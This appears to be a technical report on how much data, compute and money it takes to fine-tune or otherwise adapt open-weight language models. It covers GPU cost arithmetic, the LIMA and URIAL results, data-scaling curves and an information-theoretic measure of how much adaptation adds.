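# What it takes to change a released AI model: data, compute and skill

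## What counts as changing a released model, and how is the cost measured?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, don't release the weights of their strongest models. Others, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen series and the Allen Institute for AI, publish them, so anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models.

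A company might train a released model further to make its support assistant sound like the company, a hospital to have it draft radiology reports, and a university group to have it write decent Icelandic. Such changes can cost anywhere from cents to millions of dollars. The cost also matters to the original developer, who can't count on a property lasting after release if outsiders can replace it for a few cents.

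In this report, changing a model means altering its parameters or adding new ones, which takes GPU time. Instructions in a prompt also steer a model, often very effectively, but they don't change the weights, and their effect ends when someone deletes them.

### From pretraining to release

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and the training program adjusts all the parameters to make the correct token more likely. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as a page of exam problems would. Post-training is everything done afterwards, by anyone, to shape how the model behaves, and it turns the base model into an assistant.

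*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team then trained the models on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, and after that on 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach them to handle long documents. The team turned each base model into a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. The same pretraining can therefore lead to quite different assistants, and the later stages use a small fraction of the tokens.

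An outsider's options depend on which stages of this sequence the developer releases. Starting from a base model's weights, they can choose the assistant's manner from scratch, but they have to supply all of the post-training. A finished assistant already converses and follows instructions, but it also has habits that they may want to remove. Outsiders can't always choose between the two, because some developers release only the finished assistant. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, for example, has no released base model. For Olmo 3, by contrast, the institute also published the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (weights saved partway through training), so an outsider can start from almost any stage.

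A hosted fine-tuning service gives the customer much less control. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can query the resulting private variant but never receives its weights. The provider decides which training methods to offer, can inspect the examples, and can withdraw the variant later. The customer, however, needs no GPUs and very little knowledge of training.

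### The methods in outline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the training program usually scores only its predictions of the answer. The result is a new set of weights, as large as the original, that makes answers of that kind more likely.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, carries out the update with fewer computing resources. It freezes the model and trains small matrices added beside the existing ones. A layer that multiplied its input x by a matrix W, computing Wx, now computes Wx + BAx, and training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. The output is a small file that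 the user loads on top of the original model. LoRA can be combined with any of the other methods because it determines which numbers are trained but not what they are trained on.

Continued pretraining resumes next-word training on a large body of plain text from a particular field or language, with no prompts or answers. The resulting model handles that material better, but it often needs post-training afterwards, because text such as legal judgments doesn't teach a model to hold a conversation.

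In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. The student may train on the teacher's written answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information, but an outsider can rarely get them from a commercial service. Training on the written answers is SFT, and it is called distillation because the answers came from a teacher model.

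Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems and an automatic way to check answers, such as a known numerical answer or a set of software tests. It does not need worked solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that pass the check more probable. The model then succeeds more often on problems of that type.

### The compute rule

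The standard measure of training effort is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For an ordinary language model the rule of thumb is

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes, counting repeats. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, a study from the computer maker Lenovo, split the six into two parts. The forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, takes about 2ND: each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about 4ND, because the program works out two things, how the error depends on the signals passing between layers and how it depends on the weights themselves.

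Dividing a job's FLOPs by the rate the hardware sustains gives the time it takes. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Real jobs lose much of that to moving data. Wani and colleagues cite 38% to 43% of peak for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, so 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second is a fair round figure for a well-run job.

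Take a model of 7 billion parameters and a thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each, and let the model see them three times. That makes 3 million tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^6) = 1.26 × 10^17 FLOPs.

An H100 gets through this in 315 seconds. At $2 per GPU-hour (one graphics processor for one hour) the run costs 17.5 cents, so call it five minutes and 20 cents. Now give the same model 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining:

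6 × (7 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^10) = 2.1 × 10^21 FLOPs.

That takes about 1,460 GPU-hours and $2,900. By the same rule, pretraining such a model on 5.9 trillion tokens would take 172,000 GPU-hours, or about $344,000. All three jobs use the same model and chip, so their costs range from cents to hundreds of thousands of dollars only because the number of tokens differs.

We can check the 6ND rule against Olmo 3, because Ettinger and colleagues report the speeds they measured. The 7-billion-parameter model processed 7,700 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, 50 billion tokens take about 1,800 GPU-hours, nearly a quarter more than the rule gives. The most likely cause is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The rule leaves out this step, which takes more computation as the text gets longer, and Olmo 3 trained on stretches of 8,192 tokens. Attention makes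 up a smaller share of the work in the 32-billion-parameter model, and at its measured speed of 1,960 tokens per second, training takes only 6% longer than the rule gives. Errors of this size don't matter when the quantities being compared differ by factors of a thousand.

### Where the rule misleads

LoRA cuts the compute by about a third, far less than the 99% one might expect from its parameter count. The frozen weights still take part in the forward pass, and the error signal still has to travel back through them to reach the added matrices. LoRA skips only most of the work of computing how the error depends on the weights, which is roughly 2ND of the 6ND. The large saving is in memory. Ordinary training keeps around 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. That comes to about 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the standard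 H100 has 80. The five-minute run above would therefore need more than one card or some memory-saving technique if it updated every weight, but with LoRA it fits easily on one.

Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model causes a bigger error. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so N should be the number of parameters active per token. Wani and colleagues estimate that distilling an 8-billion-parameter student from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, takes 622 H100-hours. Training the student takes only 21 of those hours, and generating the training examples with DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, takes the rest. The estimate counts all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, although only about 37 billion are active per token. Using the active parameters instead reduces the teacher's share from about 600 hours to 32.

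But other assumptions push that estimate down. It allows 750 tokens per example for 800,000 examples, though three-quarters of them are step-by-step reasoning, which commonly runs to several thousand tokens. At 7,500 tokens per example, every term in the estimate would be ten times larger. It also assumes that generating text with the teacher model uses a GPU as efficiently as training does, which is optimistic. The total could easily be several times too high or too low.

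The name of a method is a poor guide to how much compute it takes. The same study gives 1,053 H100-hours for what it calls fine-tuning, more than for distillation, but only because the model processes 30 billion tokens in its fine-tuning example and 600 million in its distillation example.

The rule fails for reinforcement learning, because most of the time goes into generating attempts. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, and each attempt runs to 4,000 tokens. Training on the resulting 64 million tokens takes just under two hours on an H100. Generating them takes only a third as many FLOPs, because it requires only the forward pass, but the chip works through those FLOPs more slowly. The model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the active weights from memory for each one. Batching many attempts helps up to a point. If the chip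 sustains a tenth of its training speed during generation, generation takes more than six hours, over three-quarters of the total. How well the software keeps the chips busy then matters as much as the size of the model. Ettinger and colleagues report that improvements to their methods and infrastructure made RL training four times as fast.

### What a GPU-hour costs now

Two dollars an hour is a convenient figure for renting an H100, but it is low for late 2026. In the price history published with *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, the composite H100 rate falls from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stays near $2.80 until March 2026. The discount for committing to a year has also shrunk. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35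 by March 2026, with on-demand capacity sold out.

Reported H100 rental prices for the autumn disagree. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual transactions at smaller cloud companies, at $2.74, with a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 by 28 November. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing H100 rents up 35% since January. Applying that increase to SemiAnalysis' January price gives about $3.80, well above either EconoTimes reading, so these indexes evidently track different sets of sellers. Large clouds charge still more. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a page by the consultancy IntuitionLabs with an update from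 October 2026, lists $5.97 per H100-hour for reserved blocks at Amazon and a range of $1.49 to $6.98 across providers.

| Rent per H100-hour | 1,000 examples, seen three times | 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (round figure) | $0.18 | $2,900 |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $0.24 | $4,000 |
| $2.95 (28 November 2026) | $0.26 | $4,300 |
| $3.53 (median advertised, October 2026) | $0.31 | $5,100 |
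| $5.97 (Amazon, reserved blocks) | $0.52 | $8,700 |

A training cost calculated at $2 an hour would therefore be about 50% higher for a short rental at the end of 2026. The cost also depends on the chip. EconoTimes lists the H200 at $6.88 an hour. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates no faster, so a job that fits on an H100 would cost more than twice as much on an H200.

Teacher outputs are priced differently from GPU time, since people usually buy them by the token. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. Rents rose, which implies that teacher outputs became cheaper to buy while the GPU time to train on them became more expensive.

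### The final run and the project

All the figures so far are final-run costs, which cover only the training run that produced the published model. Headline prices are nearly always final-run costs too. Ettinger and colleagues cite the best-known example, $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, which is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by a market rental rate. They also give a fuller figure for their own 32-billion-parameter model, about $2.75 million at $2 an hour, which includes repeated runs, evaluation and time lost to crashes.

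The project cost is the total spent on changing the model, including failed runs and runs that only served to find good settings. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for example, people commonly try four or five values for the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and keep one. Evaluation also takes GPU time, a lot of it when the model writes thousands of tokens per test question. In one radiology study, the final run cost $1.17 and all the runs together cost $67.

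GPU-hours don't include the cost of preparing data or the engineer's time. Suppose a specialist who charges $60 an hour spends fifteen minutes on each of the thousand examples in the five-minute run. The examples cost $15,000 and the training costs 20 cents. If a teacher model writes the examples instead, the cost falls to the price of its tokens plus the time of someone who checks their quality. One afternoon of an engineer's time costs more than hundreds of such runs. For small changes to a model, then, a report that gives only the compute cost leaves out nearly all of the total. Compute is a larger share of the cost when training on 50 billion tokens, though collecting and cleaning that much text is also a lot of work, for example in a language with few websites.

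Headline figures also leave out the compute used to train the starting model. Wani and colleagues describe distillation as over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, with 622 H100-hours against 1.26 million. But the student in the comparison is a Qwen model that had already been pretrained, and the 622 hours of modification would have achieved very little without the 1.26 million that Alibaba had already used. The smaller number is fine for someone who downloads the weights, since they don't have to repeat the earlier training, but it is not the total compute needed to make a capable model.

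### Cost curves

The cost of teaching a model medicine depends on how much medicine it has to learn. A cost curve shows this relationship by plotting performance on a test against the number of examples, the compute or the money used. Each step along the horizontal axis usually represents a tenfold increase. The amount needed to reach a target score can be read off the horizontal axis at the point where the curve reaches that score.

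The resources needed to change a model depend on the target score. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test before any training, 60% after a thousand examples, 70% after ten thousand and 72% after a hundred thousand. Reaching 72% takes a hundred times as many examples as reaching 60%, and 80% may be unreachable with this method, however many examples are used. Which of two methods takes fewer resources can also depend on the target, because one may improve quickly and then level off while the other starts slowly and keeps improving.

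The curve also depends on the test. Wani and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 610 H100-hours (under the same doubtful assumptions as before). The score rose from 10% to 50.4% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 30.4% to 49% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The same training therefore added about 40 points on one test and 19 on the other, and we can't tell from either pair of scores what half the training would have achieved.

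The scoring method can also affect the shape of the curve. Ettinger and colleagues note that small models score no better than chance on some tests, so a plot of their accuracy stays flat and early training seems to achieve nothing. They therefore also measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which can rise long before accuracy does. A flat stretch at the start of a curve may mean that the training isn't working, or that the test isn't sensitive enough to show its effect.

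## How few examples turn a base model into an assistant?

When a base model is trained to be an assistant, people's ratings of its answers level off after about a thousand examples, but its scores on tests with right and wrong answers keep rising as examples are added. Much of the disagreement over how much training an assistant needs comes from this difference.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, using supervised learning and no reinforcement learning. They were testing their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Web text includes forum quarrels, exam papers and patient explanations,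 and a base model can continue any of them. If the hypothesis is right, an assistant is a base model that has learned to write the patient explanation every time, and a small set of examples should be enough to teach it that.

### Choosing the thousand

Zhou and colleagues took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from a Reddit forum. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted the prompts to vary as much as possible and the answers to be similar in style. For instance, they kept only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and threw out any that were very short, very long or in the first person. The answers they wrote themselves often begin by acknowledging the question.

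The whole set is about 750,000 tokens, and the model went through it 15 times. By the 6ND rule, that is 4.4 × 10^18 FLOPs, or about three H100-hours, which would cost $6 at $2 an hour. Training a model of this size would need the memory of at least thirteen cards, each running for about a quarter of an hour. At the specialist's pace and pay assumed earlier, the 200 handwritten examples alone would cost $3,000. Zhou and colleagues name the effort of preparing examples as the main limitation of their approach.

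The researchers also had to decide by hand when to stop training. Normally, a model has been trained too long when it gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. Here the answers kept improving while those predictions got worse, so they read the model's answers to 50 prompts kept out of training and picked a version from between the fifth and tenth pass through the training data.

### What the raters preferred

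In the main evaluation, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. All four were the versions available in April 2023. These percentages include ties, so the raters preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases, but this is still a strong result for three GPU-hours of training.

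LIMA also did better than a version of Alpaca with the same number of parameters and 52 times as many training examples. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had made the original *Alpaca* at Stanford earlier that year. They had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write 52,000 instructions and answers, starting from 175 that people had written. Generating the data cost under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took three hours on eight A100s, the chip before the H100, and cost under $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times, though the judges were the project's five student authors. Alpaca also made things up more often than text-davinci-003, and in one example it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

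To find out why fewer examples could work better, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, filtering for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Training on Stack Exchange's varied questions also produced a clearly better model than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions, but the sites also differ in other ways. The grade stayed flat as the number of filtered examples grew 16-fold.

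A few well-chosen additions, however, fixed particular weaknesses. The 1,000 examples contain no conversations longer than one exchange, and in six of ten test conversations LIMA failed to follow the prompt within three turns. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76% and cut the failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. From six examples with formatting requirements, the model learned to produce documents with a prescribed structure, including a marketing plan, a type of document that was not in the training data.

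The study includes no benchmark of mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. The researchers wrote most of the test prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that the writers of the test and training prompts had been in contact. They report that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak answer.

### Three examples and no training

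If later training only selects a format, a prompt might do the same job. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a fixed prompt called URIAL, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The 1,011-token prompt describes the assistant and gives three sample questions with carefully styled answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the answers to 1,000 requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, each on a scale of 1 to 5.

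With this prompt, the Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. Llama 2 70B scored 4.74, compared with 4.67 for Meta's chat version. The weaker Llama 2 7B scored 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47 but far above the 2.90 it scored with a bare question-and-answer template. The operator has to send the prompt with every request, but can store and reuse most of the computation for it.

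Lin and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning had changed the models' predictions. They had a fine-tuned model write an answer. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where the fine-tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals.

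This measure makes the two models look more alike than they are. The base model always continues text the fine-tuned model has already written, so the measure doesn't test whether it can start an answer itself. The measure also weights every token equally, so one wrong digit in a 200-token maths solution hardly affects the average, even though it makes the result wrong. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

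### Style without knowledge

A model can get high ratings despite large gaps in what it knows. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model's coding and general-knowledge scores didn't improve either.

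The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list in 13% of cases. The imitation model did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The crowd workers saw confident, well-organised text and often lacked the expertise or time to check it. Their ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added data.

The same 13-billion-parameter model did much better, scoring 27%, after training on a narrow dataset of 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has. They therefore agree with the first half of the superficial alignment hypothesis, that abilities come mainly from pretraining, and they recommend better base models over more imitation data. They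 dispute the belief that a model which sounds like ChatGPT must be nearly as capable.

Their conclusion about imitation has held up less well for reasoning. In the comparison by Wani and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B became much better at competition mathematics by learning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In 2025, the LIMO and s1 papers reported large gains in mathematics from about a thousand worked solutions or fewer. Those solutions show each step of the reasoning, which ordinary chat answers mostly leave out.

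*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compared ratings and accuracy on the same models. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The maths-trained copy solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA copy 14.7%. But when GPT-4o was asked to pick the better answer, it chose the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained copy's in 0.24%. On multihop questions, which require combining two facts, GPT-4o did, however, prefer the more accurate copy, by 57% to 20%.

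They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. Someone who only glanced at the output after 100 examples could therefore miss that more training would still improve the model's reasoning.

### What ten times the data buys

Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 100 to 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset allowed, and found that accuracy followed a power law:

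P = a × D^(1/b),

where P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Under this formula, ten times as many examples always multiply the score by 10^(1/b). For Llama 3 8B on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the factor is 1.35:

- 100 examples: 19.47 × 100^(1/7.66) = 35.5%
- 1,000 examples: 48.0%
- 10,000 examples: 64.8%

The curve's value at 1,000 examples is close to the 46.5% that the researchers measured. Its value at 10,000 goes slightly beyond their data, since the maths set has only 7,500 examples. Each extra percentage point takes an average of 72 more examples between 100 and 1,000, and 535 between 1,000 and 10,000. The curve keeps rising, but each point takes more examples than the one before. Doubling the score takes 2^b times the data, or about 200 times for maths.

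The factor depends heavily on the task. These values for Llama 3 8B follow from the fitted constants:

| Task (training data) | Score with 100 examples | Score with 1,000 examples | Factor for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 35.5% | 48.0% | 1.35 |
| Multihop questions (SubQA) | 20.9% | 28.1% | 1.34 |
| Following instructions (Conifer) | 45.7% | 55.5% | 1.21 |
| Following instructions (Dolly) | 38.5% | 42.9% | 1.12 |
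| Coding (StarCoder Self-Align) | 33.0% | 36.4% | 1.10 |

The two instruction-following rows use the same test and differ only in training data. Conifer's prompts contain many detailed constraints, like the test's, while Dolly's are simple requests such as how to start running. According to the fitted curves, a little over 200 Conifer examples improve the score as much as all 15,000 from Dolly. This fits the LIMA finding that the choice of examples matters more than their number, although the scores here also rise with quantity.

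The formula can't hold far outside the range the researchers tested. It gives a score of zero without any training, though a base model solves some problems, and a maths score above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples. Each fit also uses only a few dataset sizes. The multihop test has only 100 questions, and the model's measured score after 1,000 examples was 36%, well above the 28% in the table.

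A larger model can stand in for more examples. In a separate fit for the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model reaches 53% on maths after 100 examples, while the 8-billion-parameter model reaches only 47% after 1,000. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied this trade-off with models of 1 to 16 billion parameters and up to 25 million examples of translation and summarisation. They measured loss, which is lower when the model predicts the reference answer better, and fitted the formula

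L = A / (X^α × D^β) + E.

Here X is the size of the model, D is again the number of examples, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. A, α and β are constants that depend on the task and method. Since X and D multiply each other, a model k times larger reaches the same loss with k^(α/β) times fewer examples. With LoRA, α was clearly larger than β, so doubling the model's size helped more than doubling the data. Either change doubles the training compute, but the larger model also needs more compute each time someone uses it.

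The best method also depended on the number of examples. Zhang and colleagues recommend LoRA, or a similar method that trains few parameters, for a few thousand examples, and updating all the weights for millions, though the crossover point varied greatly between tasks. They caution that translation and summarisation leave little freedom in the answer, so the formula may not apply to creative writing or open conversation.

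### How both findings can be right

Once a model has learned an assistant's manner, so that its answers stay on topic, strike the right tone and use lists where people expect them, another thousand examples of the same kind change little, and a rater comparing two answers sees no improvement. Mathematics leaves much more to learn, because each new problem needs its own correct chain of steps. LIMA's flat curve doesn't conflict with the rising curves of Raghavendra and colleagues, because LIMA graded answers for helpfulness while Raghavendra and colleagues checked whether they were correct.

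Researchers still dispute what the extra examples do. Raghavendra and colleagues take the rising maths scores as evidence that models don't learn all their abilities in pretraining. But the base model may already be able to solve these problems, though unreliably. In that case the examples elicit an existing ability, by getting the model to use it consistently, rather than teach a new one. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility, and accuracy scores alone can't rule it out. Later researchers have restated the hypothesis in terms of how much information the training adds, which makes it easier to test.

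The evidence on new knowledge is harder to explain as elicitation. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and fine-tuned the base model on one simple question about each. Its accuracy on unseen two-step questions about the same events rose from 12% to 37%. The accuracy of a copy first trained on multi-step reasoning about older facts rose from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore add usable facts. This is still compatible with the hypothesis that pretraining supplies "almost" all of a model's knowledge, since a hundred events are very few compared with what the model learns in pretraining.

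### Small datasets since 2025

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still advises using few but carefully chosen examples. Under its "LIMA principle", 1,000 curated examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. According to *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), researchers still disagree about how many examples to use, but they agree that the quality of the base model and the diversity of the examples matter.

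Much recent research is about finding good examples automatically, which would remove the labour that made LIMA hard to scale up. *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning* (2025) describes methods that filter large collections for quality, diversity and complexity, often using a strong model to grade the examples. The selected sets aren't always as small as LIMA. In *ClusterUCB* (2025), the selected 5% of the available data is 20,387 examples. LIMA has also become a standard small dataset for experiments, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) uses it alongside sets of 52,000 and 150,000 examples.

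The counts from LIMA, URIAL and the power-law studies all come from base models released by 2024, and newer ones probably need fewer examples to become passable assistants. Lin and colleagues found that a single example in the prompt was enough for Llama 2 70B, the strongest base model they tried. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, the model that started ahead on a task stayed ahead at every dataset size. Recent base models such as Olmo 3 have also had extra training on maths and code before release. A thousand maths examples should take them to a higher score than Llama 3 reached, but may add fewer points because the models start higher.

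## How much information does adaptation add to a model?

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis have variously cited LIMA's thousand examples, the small size of LoRA adapters and the URIAL prompt. Their sizes are hard to compare because one is a set of examples, one a set of parameters and one a page of text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) converts all of them into bits. In its experiments, about 4,400 bits, as much as a paragraph of plain text, gave a strong base model most of the score it could reach in school maths. The last few points took hundreds of times more bits. But the number of bits is a poor guide to how much GPU time or data a change needs.

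### The length of the shortest program

A task, in their definition, is a range of inputs with their probabilities, plus a rule for scoring answers. For GSM8K, the inputs are school maths problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task T at score d is then the length of the shortest program that scores at least d:

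C(T at d) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ d }

A program that solved 90% of school maths problems from scratch would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version lets the program read a model's weights, θ, at no charge:

C(T at d | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ d }

The information a model holds about a task is the length of the program needed to do the task without the model, minus the length needed with it. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

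This definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No general procedure can compute either quantity, so researchers can only write programs and measure their lengths. Each length is an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist.

Raghavendra and colleagues had taken steadily rising maths scores as evidence against the hypothesis. Under the new definition, rising scores do not contradict it, because each target score has its own complexity. This also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on how long a "short" program can be, and instead report the whole trade-off between length and score.

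### Examples, adapters and prompts as programs

In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus a file that it loads. Python's libraries count as part of the machine, so they don't add to the program's length. An adapter program loads a trained adapter stored at 16 bits per number. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them. A prompt program puts a stored prompt in front of every question. A data program loads training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before the model answers any questions.

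The examples and prompts take up little space because the model is used to compress them. With arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10, and one with a probability of 99% takes 0.014. The program has the same model, so it can reproduce the predictions and recover the text exactly. The maths training set, which expands GSM8K's to 395,000 examples, compresses to about 3 × 10^7 bits with the smallest model tested. That is about 76 bits per example, the same as nine or ten letters of uncompressed text.

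### How long the programs were

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They used GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval, a set of instructions that a script can check, such as "use only lowercase". They scored translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference. All the models in this table come from the end of the first stage of pretraining:

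| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 × 10^6 bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 5 × 10^6 bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% (its best) |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 2.5 × 10^7 bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% (its best) |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 5 × 10^10 bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% (its best) |

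Before adaptation, none of the base models solved more than 29.6% of the GSM8K problems, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.63 BLEU in translation.

Much of the 4,358-bit program is ordinary code. It must be a prompt program or a data program, because the script for an adapter program alone takes 8,376 bits. The script takes 3,704 bits for a prompt program and 2,832 for a data program, which leaves at most 1,526 bits, or 191 bytes, for the prompt or examples. That was enough to raise Olmo 3 32B from under 30% to 72%. Gaining another six points required a program 275 times as long.

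Prompts mostly scored best among the shortest programs, data programs scored best at medium lengths, and adapters scored best among the longest. A prompt can hold only as many examples as fit in the GPU's memory, and the model doesn't learn from them permanently. Data programs can hold thousands of examples because each example adds few bits. An adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model usually has millions of numbers, which makes the program long from the start, but those numbers can store what the model learned from the entire training set.

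A control experiment confirms that the short programs rely on pretraining. When the researchers repeated the procedure on an Olmo 3 7B model with random weights, no program of any length scored above 1.1% on GSM8K.

The 6.2-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 is evidently a complete copy of the fine-tuned weights, since 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up about 6 gigabytes. In principle, a script that repeated the same training from the compressed examples would reach the same score with about 4 megabytes, so the larger figure overstates how much information the score requires. The data programs in the study must have scored slightly lower, because the curve did not level off at 4 megabytes, but better training settings might close the gap. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same reasoning against BitDelta, which compresses a fine-tuned model's changes to one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3,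 that would still be a hundred times the size of the compressed training set.

### After post-training

The developers' own post-training raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. After post-training, lengthening a program beyond about 10^4 bits (1.25 kilobytes) added little for either SmolLM3 or Olmo 3 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the high scores that pretraining makes possible.

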